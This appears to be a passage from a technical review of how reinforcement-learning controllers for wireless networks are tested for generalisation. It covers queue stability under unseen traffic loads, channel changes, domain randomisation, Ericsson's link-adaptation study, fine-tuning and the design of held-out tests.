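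Each agent receives the current queue lengths and the previous slot's channel measurements from its own cell and neighbouring cells. A recurrent layer in its neural network keeps information from earlier slots. The reward is minus the total queue length in those cells, so an agent loses reward if its interference makes a neighbour's queue grow.

Zhang and Guo record a packet's delay once its last bit has arrived. If the queues are stable, they report the average delay over tests of 5,000 slots, or 100 seconds. As in the device-to-device test described earlier, this average leaves out packets still waiting at the end.

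In the main tests, the controllers' delays were similar to those of WMMSE and fractional programming on the regular grid and slightly lower in the random layout. Both baselines had current channel data from the whole network. On the test computer, WMMSE took 927 milliseconds per decision and fractional programming took 58, both far longer than a slot, while the controllers took less than 2.

Zhang and Guo then trained controllers at one traffic load and tested them at others:

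| Training load | Light load in test | Medium load in test | Heavy load in test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Good | Mixed | Unstable |
| Medium | Good | Good | Unstable |
| Heavy | Good | Good | Good |

"Unstable" means that queue lengths kept increasing, "good" means that service was satisfactory compared with the benchmark, and "mixed" means that some agents were good and others unstable. The controller trained under heavy traffic kept the queues stable at the heavy load, which shows that the network could carry that load. The other two controllers therefore failed because of their decisions.

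The table has no numbers, which limits what an operator can conclude from it. It does not give the arrival rates for the three loads or show how close the heavy load was to the network's limit. A controller trained under heavy traffic could be "good" at light load and still cause longer delays than one trained at light load. "Unstable" could mean that one device's queue was unstable or that all 57 were. Zhang and Guo also do not say which network the table covers, whether the agents shared one policy, or how many training runs the verdicts are based on.

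The cause of the failures is also uncertain. Under light traffic, an agent rarely encounters busy neighbours, as in the border example, or long queues. To separate these two possible causes, a tester could start a light-load test with artificially long queues at one access point. If the controller fails to clear them while its neighbours are mostly silent, the unfamiliar queue lengths are the more likely cause.

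Other controllers have been less sensitive to load, at least on the measures their developers reported. *Cells on Autopilot* trained its cell-selection controller with 500 users and ran it unchanged with 100 to 1,000. At 1,000 users, it balanced the load between cells up to 26% better than the conventional rule. Better balance makes overload less likely, but checking whether every user's traffic got through requires measuring the queues. For link adaptation, however, Demirel and colleagues found that a policy trained only on full buffers did much worse under other traffic than one trained on varied networks.

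### Stability as a pass criterion

A tester can measure a controller's load limit instead of describing the controller as "good" or "unstable". The tester raises all arrival rates in small steps until at least one user's queue keeps growing, and records the highest load at which every queue stayed stable. Dividing the unmatched controller's limit by the matched controller's gives the share of usable capacity that remains despite the mismatch. In the one-user example, this share would be 95%.

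To tell a growing queue from a fluctuating one, the tester can fit a line to each user's backlog over the second half of the run, then repeat the test with a run twice as long. A stable queue has about the same average backlog in both runs, while an unstable one ends the longer run with roughly twice the backlog. Even stable queues fluctuate slowly near the limit, so the test needs several random seeds. The tester should also check each queue separately, because a network total can hide one growing queue among many empty ones.

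Testing at constant arrival rates is not enough. *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift* (2022) describes training a queue scheduler at constant rates as standard practice, although real arrival rates often vary and surges are frequent. A further test can therefore raise the load above the limit briefly, lower it again and measure how long the controller takes to clear the backlog.

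### A Wi-Fi scheduler under low, medium and high load

*Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Scheduling for Wi-Fi Multi-Access Point Coordination* reports delay figures but excludes overloaded networks. The simulation has four access points in separate offices, 30 metres apart, with 16 devices. Before each transmission period of up to 5 milliseconds, the scheduler selects a group of devices that can receive data at the same time. Its inputs are the queue length, channel quality and age of the oldest waiting packet for each device.

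The researchers compared a PPO scheduler with three fixed rules. The first selects the group with the most packets to send, the second serves the oldest packet, and the third, the traffic-alignment tracker, groups devices whose oldest packets arrived at similar times. The main measure was the 99th-percentile delay, which 99% of packets do not exceed. Each row of the table covers 100 random layouts.

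| Load per device | Layouts excluded as overloaded | Result for the learned scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 10–30 Mbit/s (low) | None | No better than the oldest-packet rule, which did best |
| 30–50 Mbit/s (medium) | None | Better than all three rules |
| 50–70 Mbit/s (high) | 41% | Better than all three rules, by a wider margin |
| 10–90 Mbit/s (mixed) | 15% | 99th-percentile delay of 65 ms, against 76 ms for the best rule |

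The researchers trained the general scheduler on loads of 10 to 90 Mbit/s per device, so all four tests fell within its training range. The tests show that one controller can handle different loads within that range, but not how it would respond to a higher load.

A layout counted as overloaded if none of the schedulers kept the 99th-percentile delay below 100 milliseconds. At high load, the learned scheduler therefore missed that limit in at least 41% of layouts. The reported delays exclude the overloaded layouts, which is reasonable for comparing schedulers on networks that at least one of them can serve. An operator also needs the excluded cases, because they indicate how often the planned load is too high.

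The simulations lasted only five seconds, so a slightly overloaded layout could stay within the 100-millisecond limit even though its queues would keep growing. For example, if arrivals exceed service by 1%, the backlog after five seconds adds only about 50 milliseconds of delay.

In another experiment, the researchers increased the number of devices from 8 to 20 and held the average total load at 800 Mbit/s, so the average load per device fell from 100 to 40 Mbit/s. The learned scheduler kept worst-case delays below the 100-millisecond limit in every included layout, which means it met the limit whenever any of the schedulers did. The share of excluded layouts ranged from 4% with 8 devices to 24% with 20. The researchers trained a separate controller for each of the four network sizes, so the results do not show whether one controller could handle the whole range.

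The researchers also trained an expert scheduler on a single layout with varying traffic. Its 99th-percentile delay on that layout was 73 milliseconds, 8% lower than the general scheduler's. On other layouts, the expert scheduler performed so much worse that they left it out of the results. A test that varies only the traffic can therefore make a specialised controller look like the better choice.

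### Four kinds of channel change

Changes in channel conditions affect stability through the service rate. Some alter the radio channel itself, while others alter only the controller's information about it.

| Change | What the controller observes | What its action achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Path loss | Correct values, perhaps in combinations missing from training | The same power causes more or less interference |
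| Fading speed | Measurements that differ more, or less, from slot to slot | A decision suits the channel for a shorter or longer time |
| Measurement delay | Older values that may look normal | The decision may suit a past channel |
| Measurement error | Wrong values | The power, user or data rate may be wrong for the actual channel |

In Zhang and Guo's simulator, path loss in decibels rises by 37.6 times the base-10 logarithm of distance. A user 250 metres from its own access point and 750 metres from an interfering one receives interference 17.9 dB weaker than the wanted signal. If the factor were 20, as in free space, the difference would be 9.5 dB. Ignoring noise, the user's rate with both access points transmitting would drop from 6.0 to 3.3 bits/s/Hz, even if every measurement were accurate.

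A direct path between transmitter and receiver also changes the fading. In the *LOLLA* test described earlier, such a path raised the block error rate to 27%. On two other unfamiliar channels without a direct path, the error rate was 8.8%, close to the 9.1% target. Training on both kinds of channel reduced the error rate on the direct-path channel to 9.4%, with slightly lower throughput there (159 instead of 165 Mbit/s).

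This worked because the controller's inputs included four channel statistics that help tell the two kinds of channel apart. A controller with the same mixed training but without these statistics was too cautious on one kind of channel and too aggressive on the other.

**Fading speed.** The standard link-adaptation rule raises its SINR estimate by 0.1 dB after each success and lowers it by 1 dB after each failure. Recovering from one failure therefore takes ten successes, or at least 5 milliseconds with half-millisecond slots. At a Doppler frequency of 200 Hz, the channel changes substantially within 2.5 milliseconds, before the estimate can recover. LOLLA's throughput was 15% higher than the rule's at 50 Hz and 92% higher at 200 Hz, but each frequency had its own separately trained controller. Unlike the 2018 Doppler tests by Nasir and Guo, these results do not show how a controller performs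 at a speed it was not trained for.

Faster fading also harms methods that do not learn a policy in advance. In *Federated Learning-Assisted Optimization of Mobile Transmission with Digital Twins* (2026), every method violated its service constraints more often as users moved faster, because its decisions relied on past channel gains. Versions that recalculated their decisions over shorter intervals were much less sensitive to speed. A test report should therefore state how often the controller updates its decisions.

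**Measurement delay.** In a simple fading model, a measurement taken d slots ago has a correlation of ρ^d with the current channel, where ρ is the correlation between consecutive slots. If ρ is 0.9, a three-slot delay lowers the correlation to 0.73. Faster fading with ρ = 0.73 would give the same correlation after one slot. But in the delayed case, successive measurements still change slowly, so a controller that infers the fading speed from them would overestimate how well they match the current channel. Longer delays therefore need their own tests, even if the controller has been tested at higher speeds.

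Queue information, like channel measurements, can arrive late. Zhang and Guo delay only the channel measurements and assume that agents receive their neighbours' current queue lengths. A test for deployment should delay both by the times expected in the real network.

**Measurement error.** Errors of the same size can have very different effects depending on their direction. Suppose the true SINR is 10 dB, which supports 3.46 bits/s/Hz. If a link-adaptation controller receives a measurement of 7 dB, it selects a rate of 2.59 bits/s/Hz and loses 25% of the possible throughput. If it receives a measurement of 13 dB, it selects 4.39 bits/s/Hz, which is more than the channel can carry, and the whole transmission is likely to fail. A test should include constant bias in both directions as well as random noise, because noise that averages to zero does not reproduce the effect of a device that always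 reports too high a value.

Iradukunda and colleagues gave their controller exact, current channel data and do not claim that it is robust to imperfect measurements. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to QoSAware Load Balancing in 5G Cellular Networks* (2025) trained and ran its controller with noisy observations but left severe reporting delays and missing data for later work. It limits its claim of robustness to the range of uncertainty tested.

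To isolate the effects of delay and error in the controller's inputs, a tester can alter only those inputs while replaying the same recorded channels and arrivals. Any change in performance then comes from the altered inputs. Testing changes in path loss or fading speed requires new channels, so the tester also needs a controller matched to the new conditions to show how much harder they are. Later tests should combine input delay and error with these channel changes, since a delay that is harmless for pedestrians may cause failures for vehicles.

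### Realistic channels from a single site

*Hierarchical Cooperative MARL for Joint Downlink PRB and Power Allocation* (Ebrahimi Dorcheh, Seyfi and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of replay to compare controllers. One agent divides the spectrum between users in units called resource blocks, and another divides the power. The simulator traces radio paths through a street canyon, where a rooftop base station serves four vehicles on predefined routes. Each method ran on the same stored sequence of channels.

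At equal power, the learned controller achieved a mean cell throughput of 79.9 Mbit/s, compared with 75.7 Mbit/s for proportional-fair scheduling. Its 10th-percentile throughput was 19% higher, but this measures the cell's total throughput at its worst moments, not the throughput of the worst-served vehicle. Jain's fairness index fell slightly, from 0.923 to 0.910.

The study covers one cell in one street and reports no test at an unseen site. Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues do not say whether they kept the evaluation channels out of training. They call the evaluation "matched-channel" because all methods received the same channels, which makes the comparison fair but does not test transfer. They also do not include interference from other cells, and they leave scheduling based on queue lengths to future work.

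### When one bad channel starves another user

A sudden channel change can make a service target impossible to meet, and a scheduler that keeps trying to meet it may leave other users with too little service. Steiger and Li (2026), in *On the Robustness of Age for Learning-Based Wireless Scheduling in Unknown Environments*, simulated this with two links that cannot transmit in the same slot. Both links normally succeed in 90% of attempts. Link 1 has to deliver a packet in 80% of slots and link 2 in 10%. For half of the run, link 1's success rate drops to 50%, so it would miss its target even if it used every slot.

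The schedulers keep a virtual queue for each link, which counts the deliveries still owed. If link 1 gets every slot during the bad period, its queue still grows by about 0.3 per slot, while link 2's grows by only 0.1. Schedulers that prioritized the longer queue therefore kept choosing link 1 and neglected link 2, and they did not recover after the channel improved. Steiger and Li's alternative uses the age of the oldest delivery owed on each link. For link 2, this age rises by one in every slot it waits, so it is soon scheduled. This scheduler never neglected link 2 completely and recovered quickly.

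The failure to recover is partly due to the test settings. Once both channels are good again, the two targets need 0.8/0.9 + 0.1/0.9 = 100% of the slots, which leaves no capacity to clear a backlog. A test with some spare capacity would show whether the older schedulers recover slowly or not at all.

These schedulers learn success rates while they run, but a frozen controller that uses queue lengths could make the same mistake. A tester can check for this by temporarily degrading one user's channel and recording the service every other user receives during and after the degradation.

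### A mathematical bound on the loss

Simulations cover only the conditions that a tester chooses. Termehchi, Hossain and Woungang (2025), in *Koopman-Based Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning With Application to Wireless Communications*, instead derive a limit on how much a trained controller's total reward can change. They treat the controller and its environment as one system and describe its average behaviour with a linear model:

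next average state = K × current average state + w

The matrix K comes from recorded runs, and w is a disturbance representing the change in conditions. The method is named after the Koopman operator, which describes a non-linear system as a linear one with infinitely many dimensions. K is a finite approximation of that operator.

The next step is to calculate how strongly the system can amplify a disturbance. If the state is a single number and K is 0.99, a constant disturbance w eventually shifts the state by w/(1 − 0.99), or 100w. For a matrix, a quantity called the H∞ norm gives the largest amplification over all frequencies at which the disturbance might vary. Let A be this amplification for the state, B the corresponding factor from state to action, and D the size of the disturbance. The bound is then

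change in total reward ≤ L × (Q + AD + BAD + C) / (1 − γ)

where L limits how fast the reward can change with the state and action, γ is the discount factor, and Q and C measure how far individual runs stray from their average under the new and the old conditions.

Termehchi and colleagues applied the method to a drone that moves to keep 20 mobile users covered, but not to a scheduler or power controller. A was 14,545 for a controller trained with PPO and 2,914 for one trained with soft actor-critic (SAC), another reinforcement-learning method. When they changed the users' speed, the noise power and the absorption of the signal by air, the PPO controller's reward changed more than the SAC controller's, as expected from the bound. With only two controllers, however, the ranking could easily be correct by chance.

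The bound is too loose to be a useful guarantee here. Apart from a term for breaking the speed limit, the reward in each step lies between 0 and 1, so it cannot change by more than 1 per step. Even if Q and C were zero, the bound for SAC would fall below that limit only if L × D were less than about 0.0003. For example, if moving one metre could change the reward by 0.01, the disturbance would have to be smaller than 3 centimetres. The bound also cannot be calculated from training data alone, because Q has to come from the new conditions.

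Some of the assumptions also fail in the drone example. The amplification is a valid limit only if disturbances die out, which requires every eigenvalue of K (the factors by which its basic patterns grow or shrink in each step) to have a magnitude below 1. The largest published eigenvalues are slightly above 1 for both controllers. If K were the single number 1.0001, the formula would give a finite amplification of 10,000, but a single disturbance would grow past 10,000 times its original size after about 92,000 steps. The excess over 1 may be an estimation error, but the proof does not cover eigenvalues above 1.

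The proof also requires a reward that changes gradually, but this reward jumps whenever a user gains or loses coverage. The controller's only inputs are the positions of the drone and the users, so more noise would not change the drone's flight path. The model would then contain no disturbance, even though the drone would serve fewer users. The bound therefore does not account for channel changes that affect only what an action achieves.

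## Training on varied networks and testing on held-out ones

Several of the controllers described so far failed because they trained under a narrow range of conditions, such as light traffic or one kind of fading. Domain randomisation widens the range by training one controller on many simulated networks with randomly drawn parameters. This can produce a controller that works at many sites, but it makes test results harder to interpret, because a test network can be new to the controller and still closely resemble thousands of its training networks.

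### How domain randomisation works

The developers first list the simulator parameters that differ between sites, such as cell size, number of users and user speed, and set a range for each. At the start of every training episode, the program draws a value for each parameter and builds a network from these values. The controller then trains on that network in the usual way. Once performance stops improving, the developers freeze the controller.

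*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025), which describes this procedure for robots, gives the learned value of action a in situation s as an average:

Q(s, a) ≈ average of Q(s, a; φ) over the randomised parameters φ

Averaging does little harm if the controller's inputs reveal what kind of network it is in. In the earlier example with two transmitters, the reward for transmitting while the neighbour is active is −3.5 at the border and +3.5 behind the wall. If the inputs look the same in both cases and 80% of the training networks have the wall, the average reward for transmitting is +2.1, so the controller learns to transmit even at the border.

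The same paper states that the controller will be able to perform in the target environment if the randomised range covers that environment's true parameters. This is too optimistic for infrastructure, because training maximises average performance and can leave rare failures uncorrected. A controller that gains 10% in 99% of networks and loses 50% in the remaining 1% still has an average gain of 9.4%.

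### What it costs

The number of possible networks grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each allow nearly ten million combinations, and an eleventh raises that to 49 million. Random sampling makes this manageable, since 1,500 sampled networks would include any given pair of values of two parameters about 60 times, but they would miss most combinations of five or more values.

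Drawing parameters independently can also produce impossible networks. For example, a program that draws speed and location separately may place a user inside a building at 108 km/h. Such cases waste training time and may teach the controller to be needlessly cautious. Drawing related parameters together avoids some of these cases. *Cells on Autopilot*, which presents a cell-selection controller, used real tower positions and placed users only on streets or inside buildings. This keeps the networks realistic but ties them to one region.

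Training can become unstable as well. The *Cells on Autopilot* researchers first tried the actor-critic method A2C, which did not converge. They suspect that this was because total throughput differed between random seeds, so a high reward could mean a good decision or merely an easy network. Their reward therefore compares throughput with a moving average of past performance:

throughput reward = current throughput / average past throughput − 1

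The reward is then 0.1 both for an increase from 10 to 11 Mbit/s in a quiet network and for one from 100 to 110 Mbit/s in a busy network.

Training on new networks can also overwrite what the controller learned on earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. *Design Principles for Model Generalization and Scalable AI Integration* (Soldati, Ghadimi and colleagues, 2023) attributes this risk partly to limited memory for storing past experience, and recommends collecting small amounts of data from many cells over time instead of large amounts from a few.

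### The case against a specialist for every cell

An operator could avoid these difficulties by training a separate controller for each cell. Such controllers often did better on their own networks in earlier tests. Nasir and Guo's matched controllers usually performed about 10% better, and the expert Wi-Fi scheduler had an 8% lower 99th-percentile delay on its own layout.

Soldati and colleagues at Ericsson, like Demirel and colleagues, object that so many models would be a burden to maintain. They estimate that link adaptation in a network of 1,000 cells can produce more than a million training samples per second. A general controller can learn from a small selection of these samples.

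They also compared a specialist controller with a general one trained on 3,000 random three-second scenarios. The general controller did better in all five test scenarios, even those that closely resembled the specialist's training. They attribute its lead partly to better inputs, such as the types of the serving and neighbouring cells, so the comparison does not show how much varied training contributed. Several of the same researchers later ran a larger experiment that separates the two effects.

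### Ericsson's link-adaptation experiment

That experiment is part of the 2025 study by Demirel and colleagues and concerns link adaptation, the choice of transmission rate. The controller chooses among 28 of 5G's numbered combinations of modulation (how many bits each radio symbol carries) and coding (how much redundancy protects those bits). If the rate is too high for the channel, the base station has to resend the data.

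The standard rule, with its small steps up and larger steps down, is called outer-loop link adaptation, or OLLA. It corrects the SINR estimate because devices' channel reports are imprecise and soon out of date. The estimate stops drifting when the upward and downward steps balance:

failure rate × downward step = (1 − failure rate) × upward step

For a target failure rate of 10%, the downward step must therefore be nine times the upward step.

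Demirel and colleagues replaced this rule with a deep Q-network. Each episode covers one data packet, from its first transmission until it arrives or the fifth attempt fails. On attempt n, the reward is

- the spectral efficiency (bits/s/Hz), counting the resources used in all attempts so far, if the packet arrives
- −α × n, if the attempt fails

The weight α determines how much risk the controller takes. Suppose it can choose a rate of 3 bits/s/Hz that always works, or a rate of 4 that sometimes fails but succeeds on the second attempt. A second attempt doubles the resources used, so efficiency drops to 2. The faster rate is worth choosing if its chance of working the first time exceeds 50% with α = 0, 60% with α = 0.5 and 75% with α = 2.

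The experiments showed the same tendency, with the failure rate falling from above 10% at α = 0 to a few per cent at α = 2. Throughput was highest near α = 0.5, the value used in the main tests. A controller trained with another α may look better on spectral efficiency and worse on throughput, so comparisons between controllers should use the same α.

Some inputs are designed to carry over between sites. The controller receives a user's queue as the number of maximum-size transmissions needed to empty it, so the input does not depend directly on bandwidth. A recent success or failure report counts fully, but its weight declines to zero as it ages. This matters with bursty traffic, where the last report may come from long before the current transmission.

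The table lists the main randomised parameters and the default values in the tests.

| Parameter | Values in training | Default in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Antennas per array | 4 or 64 | Depends on the benchmark |
| Cell radius | 166, 300, 600, 900 or 1,200 m | 166 m |
| Bandwidth | 20, 40, 50, 80 or 100 MHz | 20 MHz |
| Transmit power | 20, 40, 50, 80 or 100 W | 20 W |
| Antennas per device | 2 or 4 | 4 |
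| Full-buffer users | 1, 5 or 10 | 10 |
| Users with bursty traffic | 5, 10, 30, 50 or 100 | 10 |
| Speed of full-buffer users | 0.67, 10, 15 or 30 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Speed of users with bursty traffic | 0.67, 1.5 or 3 m/s | 0.67 m/s |
| Receiver type in the device | Four types | The first type |
| Share of users indoors | 20%, 40% or 80% | 80% |

These values allow 1.08 million combinations, even if all devices in a network are alike. Demirel and colleagues drew 1,500 configurations and simulated each with 160 random seeds, which gave 240,000 training scenarios and about three billion training samples. Each scenario lasted five seconds, for a total of about 14 days of simulated time. Forty copies of the controller collected experience from 560 parallel simulations, and a central program trained on a mixture of that experience.

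The specialised controller had the same neural network, inputs and training settings. It trained on an equal number of simulated networks, based on three full-buffer test set-ups with new random seeds. Any consistent difference between the two controllers should therefore come from the variety of the training data. The 2023 comparison could not support that conclusion.

### Gains over OLLA

On five benchmarks, B1 to B5, the study compares the learned controller's average cell throughput with that of OLLA at a 10% failure target. The gains for B2 to B5 in the next table come from the study's comparison of neural-network designs, which seems to have used a smaller set of 40,000 training scenarios. The main tests gave similar gains, near or above 10% in B2 and about 20% in B4.

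| Benchmark | Test network | Throughput gain of the general controller | Spectral-efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| B1: single user | One cell, one outdoor user, full buffer | 2% to 5.5%, depending on distance | Not given as a number |
| B2: stable interference | Three cells, full buffers, 4-antenna arrays | 8.5% | 8.1% |
| B2: stable interference | Three cells, full buffers, 64-antenna arrays | 13.0% | 13.8% |
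| B3: dynamic interference | Three cells, bursty traffic | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| B4: fast vehicles | Three cells, full buffers, 100–200 km/h | 19.3% | 29.6% |
| B5: mixed traffic | Nine cells, file transfers and chat | 6.4% | 5.7% |

In B2 and B4, the general controller did about as well as the specialist. In B3 and B5, Demirel and colleagues report that it outperformed the specialist with gains of about "4×" and "2×". These figures almost certainly compare the two controllers' gains over OLLA, not their throughput. If the general controller had delivered four times the specialist's throughput in B3 while gaining only 8.4% over OLLA, the specialist's throughput would have been 73% below OLLA's. On the more likely reading, the specialist improved on OLLA by about 2% in B3 and 3% in B5, and the general controller delivered about 6% and 3% more data than the specialist, which is useful but far less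 than "4×" suggests.

B1 has no interference from other cells, which is close to the conditions OLLA was optimised for. Demirel and colleagues placed the user at distances from 40 to 1,250 metres and ran 50 simulations at each. The general controller beat both OLLA and the specialist at every distance. Far from the base station, it chose slightly lower rates, which reduced retransmissions. Near the base station, the specialist chose rates that were too low for the excellent channel, so it delivered less data than OLLA. An average over all distances could have hidden this failure.

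The 30% gain from graph networks mentioned earlier comes from a separate experiment, which extended the 64-antenna version of B2 from one site to three sites with nine cells. Only a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give each neighbouring cell, achieved this gain over the plain neural network. A simpler graph network without attention did not, so using a graph was not enough by itself. All the designs performed similarly in the smaller deployment.

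### Which benchmarks leave the training range

A held-out test can use conditions within the range of the training conditions (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). Demirel and colleagues say the controller did not directly encounter the benchmark conditions in training. That is plausible for all five, because the 1,500 training configurations cover only 0.14% of the possible combinations. But most individual values in the benchmarks were common in training. For example, if the configurations were drawn uniformly, about 300 of the 1,500 had the default cell radius.

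| Benchmark | What lies outside the training range | Did the specialist train on this set-up? |
|---|---|---|
| B2: stable interference | Nothing apart from the exact combination and the random seeds | Yes |
| B3: dynamic interference | Nothing apart from the exact combination and the random seeds | No |
| B5: mixed traffic | Chat traffic, and possibly the number of cells | No |
| B4: fast vehicles | Most of the speeds, and the absence of indoor users | Yes |
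| B1: single user | A network with no other cells or users | No |

B2 and B3 therefore test interpolation. They show that the controller did not just memorise its training networks, but they provide little evidence about how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions.

B5 includes a kind of traffic that was missing from training, and possibly a new network size. The training networks have three sites of three cells each according to the study's text, but a single site with three cells according to its parameter table. The controller still beat OLLA by 6.4%, but without a controller trained on B5 for comparison, we can't tell how much the unfamiliar conditions reduced its performance.

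B4 has such a comparator, a specialist trained on that set-up. The general controller trained at speeds of up to 30 m/s (108 km/h), and most of B4's range of 100 to 200 km/h lies above that limit. At least 20% of users were indoors in general training, compared with none in B4. The general controller still matched the specialist, which is the study's best evidence of successful extrapolation.

Extrapolating to higher speeds may be easy, however. At 3.5 GHz, a user moving at 30 m/s has a Doppler frequency of 350 Hz. By a common rule of thumb, the channel stays similar for about 1.2 milliseconds, hardly longer than one slot. At 200 km/h, it stays similar for about 0.65 milliseconds. At both speeds, a channel report is largely out of date by the time the controller uses it, so the best decision may change little. By contrast, the best decision can keep changing as traffic load or density moves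 beyond the training range, as it did for the queue controllers that became unstable under heavy load.

Demirel and colleagues compared eight neural-network designs on the benchmarks and recommended the one they used because of its balanced results, so the benchmarks were not fully held out either. Gains varied with the design, from 4.5% to 8.4% in B3 and from 3.1% to 6.6% in B5. In B1, some designs without layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside a neural network on a stable scale, did worse than OLLA at some distances. A final test on new benchmarks would show whether the chosen design keeps its lead.

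The results also do not show whether one general controller would outperform a specialist for each cell. The specialist in this experiment was trained on three types of network with many random seeds, so it was not adapted to one physical site, unlike Nasir and Guo's matched controllers. The study reports throughput per cell but not the 5th-percentile rate, so we cannot tell how well the worst-served users did.

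Link adaptation is also a different task from scheduling or power control. The rate it chooses mainly affects the user's own packet, whereas raising an access point's power immediately harms neighbouring users. Soldati and colleagues consider learning unnecessary for power control because simple rules already come close to the optimum. They see more potential in controlling scheduling and link adaptation together. A developer of a general scheduler can use Ericsson's training method, but would need new tests to show that it works for scheduling.

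### Fine-tuning a general controller

Fine-tuning is a compromise between the two approaches. The operator starts with a general controller and trains it briefly for each site. Yang, Li and colleagues tested this in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Wireless User Scheduling*, using networks with four base stations and ten moving users. Each base station either serves one of its nearest users at full power or stays silent.

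They first trained a separate controller in each of ten environments and tested it in the other nine. Controllers transferred well between a few pairs of environments, but transfer was generally "very limited". Naderializadeh and colleagues had got much better transfer in a similar task. One likely reason is that their training used a new random layout in every episode, whereas each of these controllers trained with the base stations in fixed positions.

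Yang and colleagues then trained a general controller for 1,000 epochs, repeatedly picking one of the ten environments at random. They fine-tuned it in each of the ten and in three held-out environments, and counted the epochs it needed to reach 90% of the reward of a centralised controller trained from scratch in the same environment.

In the three held-out environments, a centralised version needed about 50 epochs of fine-tuning. The multi-agent version, with one agent per base station, needed about 100 in two of them and more in the third. Training from scratch often took at least 300 epochs. In two of the ten original environments, fine-tuning gave the multi-agent version no advantage. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is the part of the training program that combines the agents' individual estimates into one for the whole network, since the best combination often differs between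 environments.

The initial training reduces total training only if the controller is used at enough sites. If fine-tuning takes 50 epochs per site instead of 300, it saves 250 epochs per site, so four sites offset the 1,000 initial epochs. If fine-tuning takes 100 epochs per site, offsetting them takes five sites.

This comparison favours fine-tuning, however, because fine-tuning is measured only until it reaches 90% of the reward, while the 300 epochs are for training to converge. The average reward was 24.3 for the centralised controller and 19.1 for a simple rule. Ninety per cent of 24.3 is 21.9, which is only about 53% of the gain over the simple rule. An operator should measure how well the general controller performs before fine-tuning and how long fine-tuning takes to recover most of that gain.

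Fine-tuning on a live network would also expose users to the random actions that the controller tries while learning. Fine-tuning in a simulation of the site avoids this, but it only helps if the simulation is accurate enough. Either way, each site ends up with different weights, so a test of the general controller no longer covers the controllers in service, and the operator again has many models to maintain.

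### Other kinds of held-out test

Kafle, Jagannath and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Jammer-Resilient Frequency and Power Allocation*, trained controllers for pairs of radios that must avoid a jammer. Each controller chooses one of two frequencies and one of three power levels. Kafle and colleagues argue that varied conditions are easier to create in several small networks than in a single large one.

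Researchers trained controllers in five small networks and averaged their weights. Starting from this average, they trained in each network in turn, repeatedly averaging the weights of all the agents, until the controller worked in all five. In an unseen network of size 10, it earned more reward and had more successful transmissions than a controller trained without averaging across networks. But they did not train a controller on the larger network, so the test does not show how much the change in size reduced performance.

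Kafle and colleagues also ran the controller on two pairs of physical radios, in three networks that differed from those in training. It delivered 90% to 91% of packets, compared with 72% to 76% for a rule that used the least-disturbed frequency at full power. A second table compares three types of jammer, but for two of them the baselines' delivery rates match those in the first table to two decimal places. This is probably a copying error, so the comparison needs checking before anyone relies on it.

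In other studies, the controller receives examples from the test conditions. *Generalizable Multi-Task Learning for Wireless Networks Using Prompt Decision Transformers* (Temiz, Salehi and Erol-Kantarci, 2026) trained a neural network similar to a language model to choose which base stations serve each user. The model predicts the next action from a sequence of past states, actions and rewards. In a new wireless network, it also receives a prompt of five steps from a successful run in that network.

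The study defines 12 tasks by combining six network sizes, from 5 users and 3 base stations to 15 users and 7 base stations, with two scheduling rules. On unseen tasks, the largest models matched or exceeded a PPO controller trained directly on the target network. This is few-shot generalisation, because the model first needs a good demonstration from the target network. An operator would have to get that demonstration from a controller that already works on that network, which may remove much of the reason for using the new model.

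Temiz and colleagues do not name the held-out tasks in their text, and the difficulty of the test depends on which tasks they were. If a model had trained on networks with 7 and 12 users, a test with 10 would be interpolation. A test on the largest network would be extrapolation if training had excluded that network under both scheduling rules, but it would be much easier if training had included it under one of them. The study's headline gain of up to 49% is for multi-task training, not for unseen tasks. The model also has a fixed number of inputs, enough for 15 users and 7 base stations, so it could not run on a larger network without changes.

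In *NetWorld*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2026) held out an entire type of control problem. They used three tasks: shaping radio beams, scheduling spectrum and dividing resources between services. They trained a model of network behaviour on two tasks, then adapted it to the third with 10 expert recordings. The adapted model earned higher rewards than methods trained on 300 recordings of the third task.

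This is a more ambitious test than trying a new layout, but the comparison does not isolate the benefit of training on the other two tasks, because *NetWorld* also has a different design from the baselines. That difference could explain part of its lead. Training the same design on the 10 recordings alone would show how much the earlier training contributed.

The next table summarises what each study held out and what the controller received from the test conditions.

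| Controller | Training | Held out | Received from the test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ericsson's link adaptation | 1,500 random configurations | New combinations, higher speeds, chat traffic, a single-user cell | Nothing |
| Fine-tuned user scheduling | 10 environments | 3 environments with the same numbers of base stations and users | About 50 to 100 epochs of training, more in one case |
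| Jammer avoidance | 5 small networks | A network of size 10 and three networks of physical radios | Nothing |
| Prompted cell selection | 8, 10 or 12 tasks | Unnamed tasks | Part of a successful run |
| *NetWorld* | Two types of control problem | The third type | 10 expert recordings |

### Choosing what to hold out

A new random seed is the easiest held-out test. It changes user positions or fading but not the type of network. For example, *Cells on Autopilot* tests its controller on unseen seeds but keeps the same simulated region. A harder test combines familiar values in a way not seen in training. A still harder one uses a value outside the training range or a whole category absent from training, such as a new type of traffic.

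A tester can include several of these in one design. If a scheduler is meant for four densities, from 10 to 40 access points per square kilometre, and four traffic loads, there are 16 combinations.

| Test | Removed from training | What a loss would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| New seeds | No combination | The controller depends on particular training layouts |
| New combinations | Four of the 16, chosen so that every density and every load still occurs | It has not learned how density and load interact |
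| New density | All four combinations with 40 access points per km² | It does not extrapolate to denser networks |
| New load | All four combinations with the highest load | It does not extrapolate to heavier traffic |

Each row needs its own controller, because a condition withheld for one test may appear in the training data for another. Each row also needs a second controller for comparison, trained on the same total amount of data but with the withheld conditions included.

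Withholding only one end of a range can miss failures at the other. Zhang and Guo's controllers failed only at loads heavier than those in training, so they would have passed a test that withheld only the lightest load. If nobody knows which end is harder, the tester should withhold each in turn.

The number of different held-out networks matters more than the number of simulations in each. Running thousands of seeds on three networks provides little information about a fourth. The tester should set some networks aside while choosing the design, the reward weights and the version to deploy, and test on them only once, at the end.

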